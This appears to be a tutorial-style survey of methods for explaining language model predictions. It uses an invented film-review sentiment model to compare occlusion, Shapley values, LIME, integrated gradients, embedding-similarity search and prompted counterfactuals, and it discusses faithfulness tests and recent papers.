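# Explaining language model predictions with feature attribution, embedding similarity and prompted counterfactuals

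## What does each of the three tools say about a prediction?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. People use these models to sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, and to write summaries, translations and answers to questions. The model gives no reason for its output, and the network contains far too many numbers for anyone to find the reason by reading them. The research field that tries to supply reasons is called explainability or interpretability.

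Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the prediction. Similarity search returns the texts from a known collection that are most like the input. A counterfactual is an edited version of the input, changed as little as possible, for which the model gives a different prediction. One way to get such an edit is to prompt a language model for it. All three tools produce what *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) calls local explanations, which concern a single input rather than the model's general behavior.

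An explanation can involve more than one model. The explained model is the one that made the prediction. A helper model may turn texts into vectors or write the edits, but its output is not evidence about the explained model until someone checks it against that model.

### The output that needs explaining

The simplest output is a class label. The example from here on is an invented sentiment model that gives each review a score and labels it positive if the score is above zero and negative if it is below.

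| Text | Change to the original | Score |
|---|---|---|
| not a good film | none | −2 |
| a good film | "not" removed | +2 |
| not a film | "good" removed | −1 |
| a film | both words removed | 0 |
| not a bad film | "bad" in place of "good" | +1 |

The prediction to explain is the −2 in the top row. It is a single number for a single input, so everyone who asks for an explanation is asking about the same thing.

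That agreement no longer holds for generated text. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates the problem with a prompt that asks for "The dog is black" in French, which the model translates as "Le chien est noir". If we ask what helped the model predict "noir" at that point, much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which the model had just written. If we ask which word of the prompt accounts for "noir", we hold the French words fixed, score only the prompt, and find "black". We can also ask which words of the prompt explain the whole French sentence. The scores differ between these questions even though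 the attribution method is the same.

Nguyen ran an attribution method on a model's answers to 120 factual questions and included the model's own earlier tokens among the inputs that could receive credit. Those tokens received 29% of the credit, and the words of the question received 25%. Reading such a result as proof that the prompt hardly mattered is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. It could lead someone debugging a false statement in a summary to blame the model's way of writing when the fault lay in a passage of the source document.

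Naming an alternative to the predicted word can help explain a prediction. After the words "Can you stop the dog from", a model chooses from its whole vocabulary, and an explanation of the next word usually gives most weight to the token just before it. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) examines the narrower question of why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead of "crying". That is close to a choice between two labels again, and the resulting scores are more informative.

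Attribution also needs a number to work on, and a paragraph of text is not a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, convert one into the other with functions they call scalarizers. If the model reveals its probabilities, they alter the input and compute how probable the original answer still is, as an average over its $\ell$ tokens:

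$$S = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y^o_t \mid y^o_{<t}, x).$$

Here $x$ is the altered input, $y^o_t$ is the $t$-th token of the original answer, and $y^o_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Ordinary classification is the case where $\ell = 1$ and the only token is a class label. If the model returns only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have it generate a new answer to the altered input and measure how similar that answer is to the original. This is a different quantity, but they found that for some models and tasks, certain text-only measures gave scores very similar to those from the probabilities.

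Counterfactuals have their own problem with free text. Two paragraphs can differ in wording but agree in substance, so somebody has to decide what counts as a changed answer, which isn't necessary with labels. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) used only tasks with two labels and acknowledge that this limits what their results can show about open-ended text.

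### Which words, which cases, which change

Feature attribution shows which words mattered to a prediction. In the invented example, removing "not" moves the score from −2 to +2, while removing "good" moves it only to −1, so "not" mattered more. Although "good" is a word of praise, the review scores lower with it than without it. An attribution score measures a word's effect on this model's prediction for this sentence, which may not match the word's dictionary meaning.

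Feature attribution gives scores only to words in the input. The scores cannot show that replacing "good" with "bad" would reverse the prediction, because "bad" is not in the input.

Similarity search finds known cases that resemble the new one. It usually compares embeddings, which are vectors that a model assigns to texts. The nearest neighbour is the stored example whose embedding is closest to that of the input, usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, stress that the choice of space determines what the result describes. Distances between the raw inputs mostly describe the data, while distances between the explained model's own hidden vectors at least bring the model into the comparison. A person may still misread the match. Poché and colleagues point out that someone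 shown two red, round objects may think the colour matters when the model relied on the shape.

A neighbour may have a different prediction from the input. If the stored collection contains "not a bad film", a search for neighbours of "not a good film" might well return it, because the two share three of their four words, yet the model gives them scores with opposite signs. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, distinguishes similar examples, which may have the same prediction as the input or a different one, from counterfactuals, which must have a different one. A neighbour's similarity to the input also doesn't prove that the model learned its answer from that text. Poché and colleagues put the training examples that most affected the model in a separate category, influential instances, and finding those takes other methods.

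The counterfactual shows what change would alter the answer. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) the ideal is the "closest possible world" with a different outcome, one that alters as little as possible. Kalyvas and colleagues give the formal version. For a model $f$ and a distance $d$ between texts, the counterfactual to $x$ is

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \, d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

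where $f$ returns the label. Two rows of the table meet the condition: "a good film" and "not a bad film" both get a positive score. Each is one word away from the original, and which of them is closer depends on whether $d$ charges more for a deletion or for a replacement. Nothing in the example settles that. The 2017 paper in fact recommends a varied set of counterfactuals in many situations over a single best one.

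A proposed counterfactual may also fail to change the prediction. "Not a film" still scores −1, so the label stays the same. The flip rate is the share of proposed counterfactuals that change the prediction, and minimality is how little they change the original input. Some researchers call the flip rate "validity". Others, including Kalyvas and colleagues, call it "faithfulness", which has a broader meaning elsewhere.

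### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the broader meaning of faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's prediction. An explanation of the invented score that names "not" as the decisive word is arguably faithful, because removing the word reverses the verdict. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. "The reviewer sounds disappointed" is plausible even if nothing like disappointment affected the prediction.

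Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst outcome, worse than an obviously poor explanation.

People can't reliably say whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights explained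 how the model made its predictions.

That thought experiment also shows why usefulness needs its own measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists utility, which is how much an explanation helps a user reach a goal, alongside faithfulness and plausibility. One such goal is to predict the model's answers. Simulatability is how well someone can do this on other inputs after seeing an explanation.

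Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach. Any explanation simplifies, so critics can always find inputs where it doesn't match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of sorting methods into faithful and unfaithful. This seems right, and it makes an unqualified claim that a tool "is faithful" hard to interpret.

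### Who produces the explanation

A self-explanation is an explanation that a model writes of its own prediction when asked. For example, a chatbot might classify the review "not a good film" as negative and, when asked why, write that the word "not" decided it. Here, a post-hoc explanation is the output of a fixed procedure that runs after the prediction, separately from any text the model writes. A program might, for instance, delete each word of the review in turn and record the new scores.

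Papers use the term "post-hoc" differently. In their survey, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar apply it to any method that works on a model after training, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it for explanations that the model itself writes.

Either a separate program or the model itself can produce an explanation. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) has models write both a list of the words that mattered, which imitates feature attribution, and an edited sentence meant to change the prediction. Such a list can look just like the output of a deletion program, but the model writes it as text, whereas the program removes words and measures how the prediction changes.

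Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, illustrate the written counterfactual with a job application. They asked Llama 2 whether a candidate was a good fit for a senior software engineering post, and it answered no. They then asked it to edit the résumé, in five words or fewer, so that its answer would be yes. It replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. Given the edited résumé in a new session, the model answered yes. The new session matters because the model might otherwise answer yes only because the earlier request called for it.

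The argument for having a model write its own counterfactuals is that the same weights produce both the prediction and the edit, so the model could in principle draw on its own behaviour. A separate editing model lacks this advantage, and Madsen and colleagues complain that many earlier counterfactual generators were almost independent of the classifier they were supposed to explain. But a model might also write a successful edit without any self-knowledge, by imitating how people classify and edit. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore treat a successful edit as evidence about the model's behaviour, not as a view of its internal reasoning.

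### What each tool needs from the model

Many commercial models return only text, which rules out many explanation methods. Methods that use gradients, the rates at which the output changes in response to small changes in the input vectors, require access to the network's internals. Other attribution methods only alter the input and run the model again, but they may still need the probability of each answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) calls access to these probabilities without the internals "gray-box", as opposed to black-box access, which provides only text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' text-only scalarizers are meant for black-box access.

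A prompted counterfactual asks for the least. The résumé test needs two ordinary chat sessions.

Similarity search requires access to the explained model's internals only if it searches that model's hidden vectors. If it uses embeddings from a helper model instead, it needs no access to the explained model, so its results would be the same if somebody swapped the explained model for another one.

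### Two ways of combining the tools

In 2024, Wang and colleagues combined all three tools in one system, LLMCheckup. A user chats with a language model about its behaviour and can request one explanation after another.

That interface combines the tools side by side, meaning that each runs separately and a person compares the results. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a more recent interface of the same type. The interface shows a heatmap of how strongly each input token influenced each output token, and on the same page lists similar documents from the training data of the model, OLMo.

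Combining the tools can also mean using one tool's output as another's input. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) finds the training examples whose hidden vectors are closest to the input's and calculates what share of them belong to the predicted class. It then removes a word from the input and takes the drop in that share as the word's importance. *FitCF* (2025) uses importance scores from feature attribution to guide the edit that produces a counterfactual.

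The difference affects how much evidence agreement between tools provides. If a heatmap and a separately written counterfactual both single out "not", a user has two pieces of evidence that the prediction depends on the word. If the editor changed "not" because the heatmap highlighted it, the user has only one, and any mistake in the heatmap will carry over to the edit.

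## How does feature attribution score the words of a prompt?

Attribution methods differ mainly in which changes to the input they consider when they score its words. This choice can determine whether a word counts for or against a prediction, as in the review "not a good film".

Let $n$ be 1 when "not" is in the review and 0 when it is missing, and define $g$ the same way for "good". The words "a" and "film" stay where they are. The invented model's score is $f(n,g)$, and the scores listed earlier are $f(1,1)=-2$, $f(0,1)=2$, $f(1,0)=-1$ and $f(0,0)=0$.

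### Removing one word at a time

Occlusion, which some papers call feature ablation, takes out one word, runs the model again and records the difference. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, which describes an open-source library from Meta AI, write it as

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{D\setminus\{i\}}).$$

Here $D$ is the set of all words, and $x_S$ is the input with every word outside $S$ replaced by a baseline, such as a blank. The score is $-2-2=-4$ for "not" and $-2-(-1)=-1$ for "good", so both words push the verdict on the review towards negative.

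The two scores add up to −5, although the whole review scores only −2. "Good" lowers this review's score only because it follows "not". Removing either word breaks up the pair, so occlusion counts the pair's effect twice, once in each word's score.

The method is easy to understand and takes little compute. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once for each word, so a 500-word prompt takes 501 runs. It needs only a numerical score for the output, not the model's weights.

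### Averaging over many combinations

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Applied to text, the method starts from the baseline and adds the words back one at a time. It notes how much the output changes as each word arrives, and then averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\bigr].$$

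Two words can be added in two orders. Adding "not" first changes the score by −1, from 0 to −1, and adding it after "good" changes the score by −4, from +2 to −2, so the value for "not" is the average, −2.5. "Good" adds 2 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, which averages to +0.5. The two values sum to −2, the difference in score between the review and the baseline "a film". A method is called complete if its values always sum to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

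Occlusion gives "good" a score of −1 and Shapley gives it +0.5, and both calculations are correct. Occlusion measures the effect of deleting "good" from this review. The Shapley value combines that with the effect of "good" in "a good film", which is a different review.

Calculating the scores exactly requires running the model on every subset of the words. That takes $2^d$ runs for $d$ words, or more than a million for twenty words. Software therefore samples some of the orders in which the words can be added, which gives an unbiased estimate of the scores.

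LIME also tries many combinations, but it fits a simple model to the results. It removes random sets of words, runs the explained model on each altered text $z$, and finds the linear formula that best matches the outputs:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2.$$

Each $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to texts closer to the original. The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of word $i$.

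If all four versions of the film review count equally, LIME gives the two words scores of −2.5 and +0.5, the same as Shapley. If each deletion cuts a text's weight to a quarter, the scores are −3.4 and −0.4. The second score, for "good", is zero when each deletion halves the weight and negative when deletions cut it further. A user who sees only the heatmap could not tell that the sign depends on this weighting.

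Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME with the weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. The standard SHAP library uses at most $2d+2048$ altered inputs to estimate these coefficients, according to *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

### Following the gradient

Someone who has the model's weights can calculate gradients instead of removing words. For that, the example needs a formula that also covers words that are partly present. One that matches all four scores is

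$$f(n,g) = -n + 2g - 3ng.$$

The gradient at the full review is −4 for $n$ and −1 for $g$, the same as occlusion. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of zero, $n$ and $g$ increase together from 0 to 1, so $n=g=\alpha$. The scores are $\int_0^1(-1-3\alpha)\,d\alpha=-2.5$ for "not" and $\int_0^1(2-3\alpha)\,d\alpha=+0.5$ for "good", the same as their Shapley values.

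That match depends on the formula. The function $-n+2g-3n^2g$ gives each of the four texts the same output as before, yet integrated gradients now assigns −3 to "not" and +1 to "good". The scores change only because the method also uses inputs in which words are partly present, which no one could type. Real language models have the same problem because, as Nguyen notes, a straight line between embeddings passes through points that correspond to no token. Variants that follow a different path produce different scores.

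| Method | "not" | "good" | Cost for $d$ words | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −4 | −1 | $d+1$ runs | output score |
| LIME, equal weights | −2.5 | +0.5 | as many runs as the user samples | output score |
| Shapley values, exact | −2.5 | +0.5 | $2^d$ runs | output score |
| Integrated gradients | −2.5 | +0.5 | one gradient per step on the line | weights |

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a library with ten attribution methods. It reports that attribution usually requires 10 to 100 runs of the model or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which takes seconds.

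More steps don't always make integrated gradients more accurate. Nguyen tested the method on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model switches sub-networks abruptly along the line from baseline to input, and gradients don't capture the resulting jumps in output. The median gap between the summed scores and the actual change in output was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen held the choice of sub-networks fixed, the gap at 200 steps shrank to 17%.

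### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The review would score higher without "good", even though the word's attribution is +0.5. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, it is unsafe to infer from a word's attribution how the score would change without that word.

Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. In the theorems, a user sees the scores and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near this input, for example that its output rises with a certain feature or that it falls. A good decision rule has to work for every model that fits either hypothesis, which is the usual standard in statistical testing. For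 a rich enough class of models, no rule based only on the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing, because models with identical scores can behave in opposite ways near the input.

A word can also score zero and still affect the prediction. Suppose "not a film" scored 0 instead of −1. "Good" would then raise the score by 2 when it is added first and lower it by 2 when it is added second, so its Shapley value would be zero, even though deleting it from the review would still change the score by 2.

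The theorems apply when the features vary continuously or at least take more than a few values, the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of models is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. A word that is simply present or absent has only two values, so the theorems don't strictly cover Shapley values calculated by deletion, even though the film review shows the same failure. They also don't apply to linear models, or to gradients when the question concerns an infinitesimally small change. Because the theorems concern the worst case, they provide little evidence about the typical model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on eight datasets and found that they could also mislead on average, but the datasets were tables and images, none of them text.

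"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" recommends stating the question first, then answering it directly by running the model many times on the relevant inputs. For example, to find out whether the verdict depends on the word "good", we can delete it and see whether the verdict changes. This advice favours occlusion, which the theorems don't cover because it is not complete. It also favours testing a counterfactual over inferring one from a heatmap.

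### Choosing the output, the replacement and the unit

Generated text leaves several decisions to the person who wants an explanation, and each can change the scores.

Captum scores the words of a prompt by their effect on a particular output. The user can supply the output as a string; otherwise, Captum uses the model's most likely continuation. It explains the string's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In an example from Miglani and colleagues, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and the output lists his interests as "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The name "Dave" scores +0.47 for golf, −0.26 for hiking and −0.45 for cooking. A single score for the whole list would be about −0.25 and would hide these differences, which may reflect a gender bias.

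Feature attribution can explain a predicted token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability), its probability or its log-probability. Nguyen compared all three and found that the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with one another, where 1 would mean the same order. Interpreto uses logits by default because a probability also depends on the scores of all the alternative tokens.

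The model's own generated words also complicate the scores. Nguyen describes Captum and Inseq, a sequence-generation library that builds on Captum's methods, as typically explaining one next token at a time, with the model's earlier words among the inputs. Removing those words from the list of inputs shifts their credit to the prompt and also changes how the prompt tokens rank. In Nguyen's 120 questions, only 56% of the top five prompt tokens stayed the same. The tokens that format a chat, which carry no real content, received 36% of the credit, much of it on the marker that opens the sequence.

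For this reason Nguyen proposes that every attribution claim come with an "attribution contract" of five items:

- the number being explained, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- the output in question, from one token to a whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text
- the parts of the input that can receive credit

This seems like a reasonable minimum for anyone who wants to compare two heatmaps.

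A word's score also depends on what replaces it. In the film review, deleting "good" gives the word a score of −1, but replacing it with "bad" gives $-2-1=-3$. Captum's users can choose natural substitutes, such as Seattle for Palm Coast, or draw a first name at random from a list of common ones. The score for "Dave" then measures the effect of that name compared with other names. If a blank replaced "Dave", the score would also include the effect of the gap in the sentence.

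Feature attribution can also treat a whole example as the part to remove. Miglani and colleagues gave a model four sample reviews with labels and asked it to classify "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" Compared with a prompt that had no samples, all four made the answer "Positive" less likely. The largest drop came from a glowing review labelled positive, which the person writing the prompt would be unlikely to expect.

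The last decision is how large a unit to score. Interpreto scores whole words unless the user asks for tokens or sentences. Larger units need fewer model runs, which matters for long prompts.

CafGa, the tool by Boyle and colleagues, lets users divide the prompt into units themselves. In their example, GPT-4o-mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant. The restaurant serves only steak tartare and the customer won't eat raw meat, so the model answers no. Scoring by sentence picks out the two sentences with these facts, but they also contain other material. When the user splits off phrases such as "signature and only dish", the explanation's score on a deletion test rises from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues conclude that the model reasoned correctly. That goes a little too far, since the scores show only that the phrases mattered, not how the model combined them.

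CafGa works with models that return only text. It asks the model for ten answers to each altered prompt and uses the share of answers that pass a test, such as containing the word "no", as the probability. A text with 100 segments could need 2,248 altered prompts under the SHAP library's limit, and therefore 22,480 answers. The interactive version sets its number of samples based on how long a user can be expected to wait.

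In the first part of the user study, ten people made explanations with CafGa. The six with machine learning experience rated its ease of use 5.0 on a seven-point scale and the four novices rated it 3.0, though both groups found it helpful for understanding the model. In the second part, four experts compared those explanations with ones from two automatic methods. They preferred the human-made explanation 64% of the time, against 28% for MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, and 8% for PartitionSHAP. This result is a good reason to let users choose their units, but weak evidence that the resulting scores are more faithful, because the study had only four judges and measured which explanation seemed most helpful.

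Separate scores don't show how words work together, whatever unit a method uses. Sun describes a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. A heatmap may highlight "Rodney" and "California", but it can't show that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim to "Rodney" in the evidence. Some methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases.

### Testing whether the scores are faithful

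Most tests of faithfulness remove the words with the highest scores and see what happens. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction suffers without those words. Sufficiency measures how much it suffers when only those words remain. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, calculate them as

$$\text{comp} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\bigl[\log p(a\mid x)-\log p(a\mid x_{-k})\bigr],$$

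$$\text{suff} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\bigl[\log p(a\mid x)-\log p(a\mid x_{+k})\bigr].$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $x_{-k}$ is the input without its top $k$ tokens, and $x_{+k}$ contains only those tokens. The set $K$ holds several values of $k$, for example 1 to 5. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Other papers measure sufficiency by how often the label stays the same when only the top words remain, so higher is better.

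In the film review, the full text supports the negative verdict with a strength of 2. Removing "not" lowers this to −2, a loss of 4, while removing "good" and keeping "not" lowers it to 1, a loss of 1. Ranking "good" first would swap these two losses, so both tests correctly favor ranking "not" first. Occlusion and Shapley both rank "not" first, and the tests depend only on the ranking, so they give the two methods identical results and can't settle their disagreement over the sign of "good".

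A deletion curve plots how the prediction changes as more of the top-scoring words are removed. An insertion curve starts with no words and plots the change as they are added back. Boyle and colleagues plot the percentage of words removed rather than the percentage of segments, because counting segments would give an unfair advantage to explanations with large ones.

For generated text, Nguyen argues that the test has to match the original question by altering only the parts that could receive credit and then rescoring the original answer, not a newly generated one. On the mixture-of-experts model, integrated gradients beat random rankings on 91% of the tested tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. Its scores failed to add up on this same model, so a method can violate completeness and still rank words usefully.

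Removing words can leave unnatural text, such as "Not a film" or, worse, a prompt full of blanks. Miglani and colleagues acknowledge that the model's output may not be reliable for such inputs. A large drop after a word is removed could mean that the word was important, or only that the model handles the altered text poorly. This is a serious problem for deletion tests, and also for occlusion, LIME and Shapley values, which get their scores from the same kind of input. Deletion tests may also favour occlusion, because they repeat nearly the same operation that produced its scores.

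Checking an explanation by deleting words can damage the text. One solution is to use natural replacements instead, as Captum allows. This keeps the text readable, but somebody has to choose the replacements, and the choice affects the result. Another is to compare each method with random deletions, which also damage the text. This helps, although removing "not" and removing a comma don't do equal damage. A more convincing solution is to build cases where the right answer is known in advance, so that nobody has to delete words to check the explanation.

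### Evidence from classifiers and from generative models

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, relied on deleting tokens. It compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases on two older models, BERT and BART. The two tasks were fact-checking and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The scores came from Shapley values, integrated gradients or attention (the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others). The two models, two tasks and three scoring methods gave twelve comparisons, and the researchers removed the same number of tokens in each so that longer phrases would have no advantage.

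Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the twelve comparisons, and pairs of tokens had the best in the other five. Pairs of phrases had the best sufficiency in seven. Single-token scores always did better than a random choice of words on both tests, but they often matched human annotations less closely than a random choice did. Choosing an attribution method because its highlights look sensible may therefore mean choosing a less faithful one.

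In the later study, on the use of context, the correct explanation is known, unlike in deletion tests. Sun and colleagues first asked a model a question on its own. For example, they asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and the model answered Newport. They then added a passage claiming that the club is based in Ankara. If the model now answers Ankara, the answer must have come from the passage, so a faithful explanation should highlight that passage. In other cases they used an irrelevant passage or two competing ones.

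One study tested occlusion, integrated gradients, attention and a new method called MechLight on four datasets, using five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. MechLight looks for the attention head (one of the components that move information between tokens) that did most to favour the model's answer over a rival answer, and uses that head's attention as the scores. The method therefore requires the rival answer, which an ordinary user may not know.

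The scores revealed little about which source the model had used. With a single conflicting passage, the five highest scores from occlusion typically removed 19.8% of the uncertainty about whether the answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. MechLight removed 16.5%, and integrated gradients and attention removed only about 9%. With two competing passages, MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, and occlusion removed 17.9%.

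Integrated gradients did much better at finding the answer word itself. Sun and colleagues scored each method as one divided by the rank it gave that word, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. With one conflicting passage, the median score was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for occlusion. A heatmap can therefore highlight "Ankara" quite strongly and still be a poor guide to whether the model relied on the passage.

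All the methods got worse as the passages got longer. On ConflictQA, one of the two datasets with long passages, they had difficulty ranking the answer word among the top ten. Sun and colleagues also examined 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model had copied the answer from the passage but the answer was not among the five top-scoring tokens. With short passages, the methods highlighted punctuation or words like "the" in about a third of the failures. With long passages, they often gave high scores to names and descriptions close to the answer.

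A passage's position also affected its score. When the long inputs contained two passages, occlusion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one, even after the passages were swapped. Since these opposite tendencies appeared on the same models, they can hardly both accurately describe how the models work. Sun and colleagues leave open how much of the effect is due to the models and how much to the methods.

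The study is less clear about what its results mean for deletion tests. It calls the poor results of integrated gradients and attention surprising, because both methods score well on such tests. Elsewhere it takes the better results of occlusion and MechLight as a sign that methods with higher faithfulness scores are also more useful. The first observation seems more important, because it means that a method can pass the usual tests and still fail to show where an answer came from.

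These tests used short factual answers from fairly small models, and even the longest inputs were short compared with the documents people give to chatbots. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions may behave differently. But if accuracy already drops at this length, a heatmap over a prompt of many pages should be tested separately before anyone relies on it.

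## What do similar examples in embedding space explain?

Unlike feature attribution, similarity search treats the input as a whole. Its output is easy to read because anyone can compare a new review with three old ones, but it is harder to say what the resemblance explains about the model.

### Ranking a collection by cosine similarity

The search needs a collection of texts, often the explained model's training data. A program turns each text into an embedding and stores it. When a new input arrives, the program embeds it in the same way, calculates its cosine similarity to every stored embedding and ranks the texts by this score. The user sees the top few, ideally with each text's label and the explained model's prediction for it.

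The cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is their dot product divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Suppose an encoder gives "not a good film" the vector (0.9, 0.4), and the collection contains two reviews. For "a good film", at (1.0, 0.3), the cosine is

$$\frac{0.9\times 1.0+0.4\times 0.3}{\sqrt{0.97}\,\sqrt{1.09}}=0.99.$$

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the input | Label | Model's prediction |
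|---|---|---|---|---|
| not a good film (input) | (0.9, 0.4) | | | negative |
| a good film | (1.0, 0.3) | 0.99 | positive | positive |
| a dull film | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.80 | negative | negative |

The nearest neighbour has the opposite label. The arithmetic is correct, and the match is reasonable because the two texts share a subject and differ by one word. But a user who treats the neighbour as a precedent would expect the model to classify the new review as positive.

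The same neighbour, "a good film", is more useful when shown with the model's predictions. It differs from the input only in the word "not", and the model gives the two texts different answers, so it is also a counterfactual, which the search found without generating new text. This is mostly luck, because few collections contain a text one word away from the input. When a neighbour differs in twenty words, a reader can't tell which of them changed the prediction.

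### Which model supplies the embeddings

The vectors in the table could come from a separate sentence encoder, a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Such vectors describe the texts themselves. The vectors could also be hidden states, which the explained model computes while making its prediction and which describe how that model represents the texts.

The same review can have different nearest neighbours in different embedding spaces. A sentiment model has to separate "not a good film" from "a good film" somewhere before its output. Its last hidden layer might place "not a good film" at (0.3, 0.9), "a good film" at (1.0, 0.2) and "a dull film" at (0.2, 1.0). The cosine similarity of "not a good film" is then 0.50 with "a good film" and 0.99 with "a dull film", so "a dull film" is its nearest neighbour.

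Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how far such rankings agree. They fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and compared 12 ways of ranking documents. For each test input, they drew random pairs of documents and checked whether one method's scores predicted which document another method ranked higher. Accuracy between external encoders and the explained models' internal states never exceeded 65%, where guessing gives 50%. The external encoders agreed more with simple measures of word overlap, which use no neural network, than with those internal states.

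Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 pairs of neighbour lists by hand. On maths problems, the external encoder tended to return texts related in meaning. Neighbours in the hidden states often had no obvious subject in common, and some shared only their formatting. The hidden-state lists could still show more accurately what the model treats as alike, though users may find them disappointing.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts similarity scores as meaningful only if they reflect the model's own representation, which requires searching with the same encoder that feeds the prediction. By that standard, sentence embeddings from a helper model don't explain the prediction, though they may help a user find relevant cases. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) lists its search over sentence embeddings as a white-box method, which is accurate only if the model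 being explained produces the embeddings.

An input's nearest neighbours depend on which layer's hidden states are compared, because each layer has its own geometry. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) compares the layers of image classifiers by label agreement, the share of inputs for which the nearest neighbour's label matches the network's prediction. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) tried several options on BERT and the related model RoBERTa and got the best results from the last layer.

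### What a cosine of 0.99 means

A cosine similarity can be partly an accident of training. Suppose a classifier calculates its score as $w_1h_1+w_2h_2$, where $h$ is a text's hidden vector and $w$ holds the weights. Multiplying every $h_2$ by 10 and dividing $w_2$ by 10 leaves all the scores unchanged but changes the cosines. With the vectors in the table, "a dull film" goes from 0.80 to 0.99 and "a good film" stays at 0.99, so two reviews that clearly differed in similarity to the input are now almost tied. With other vectors, the order can reverse.

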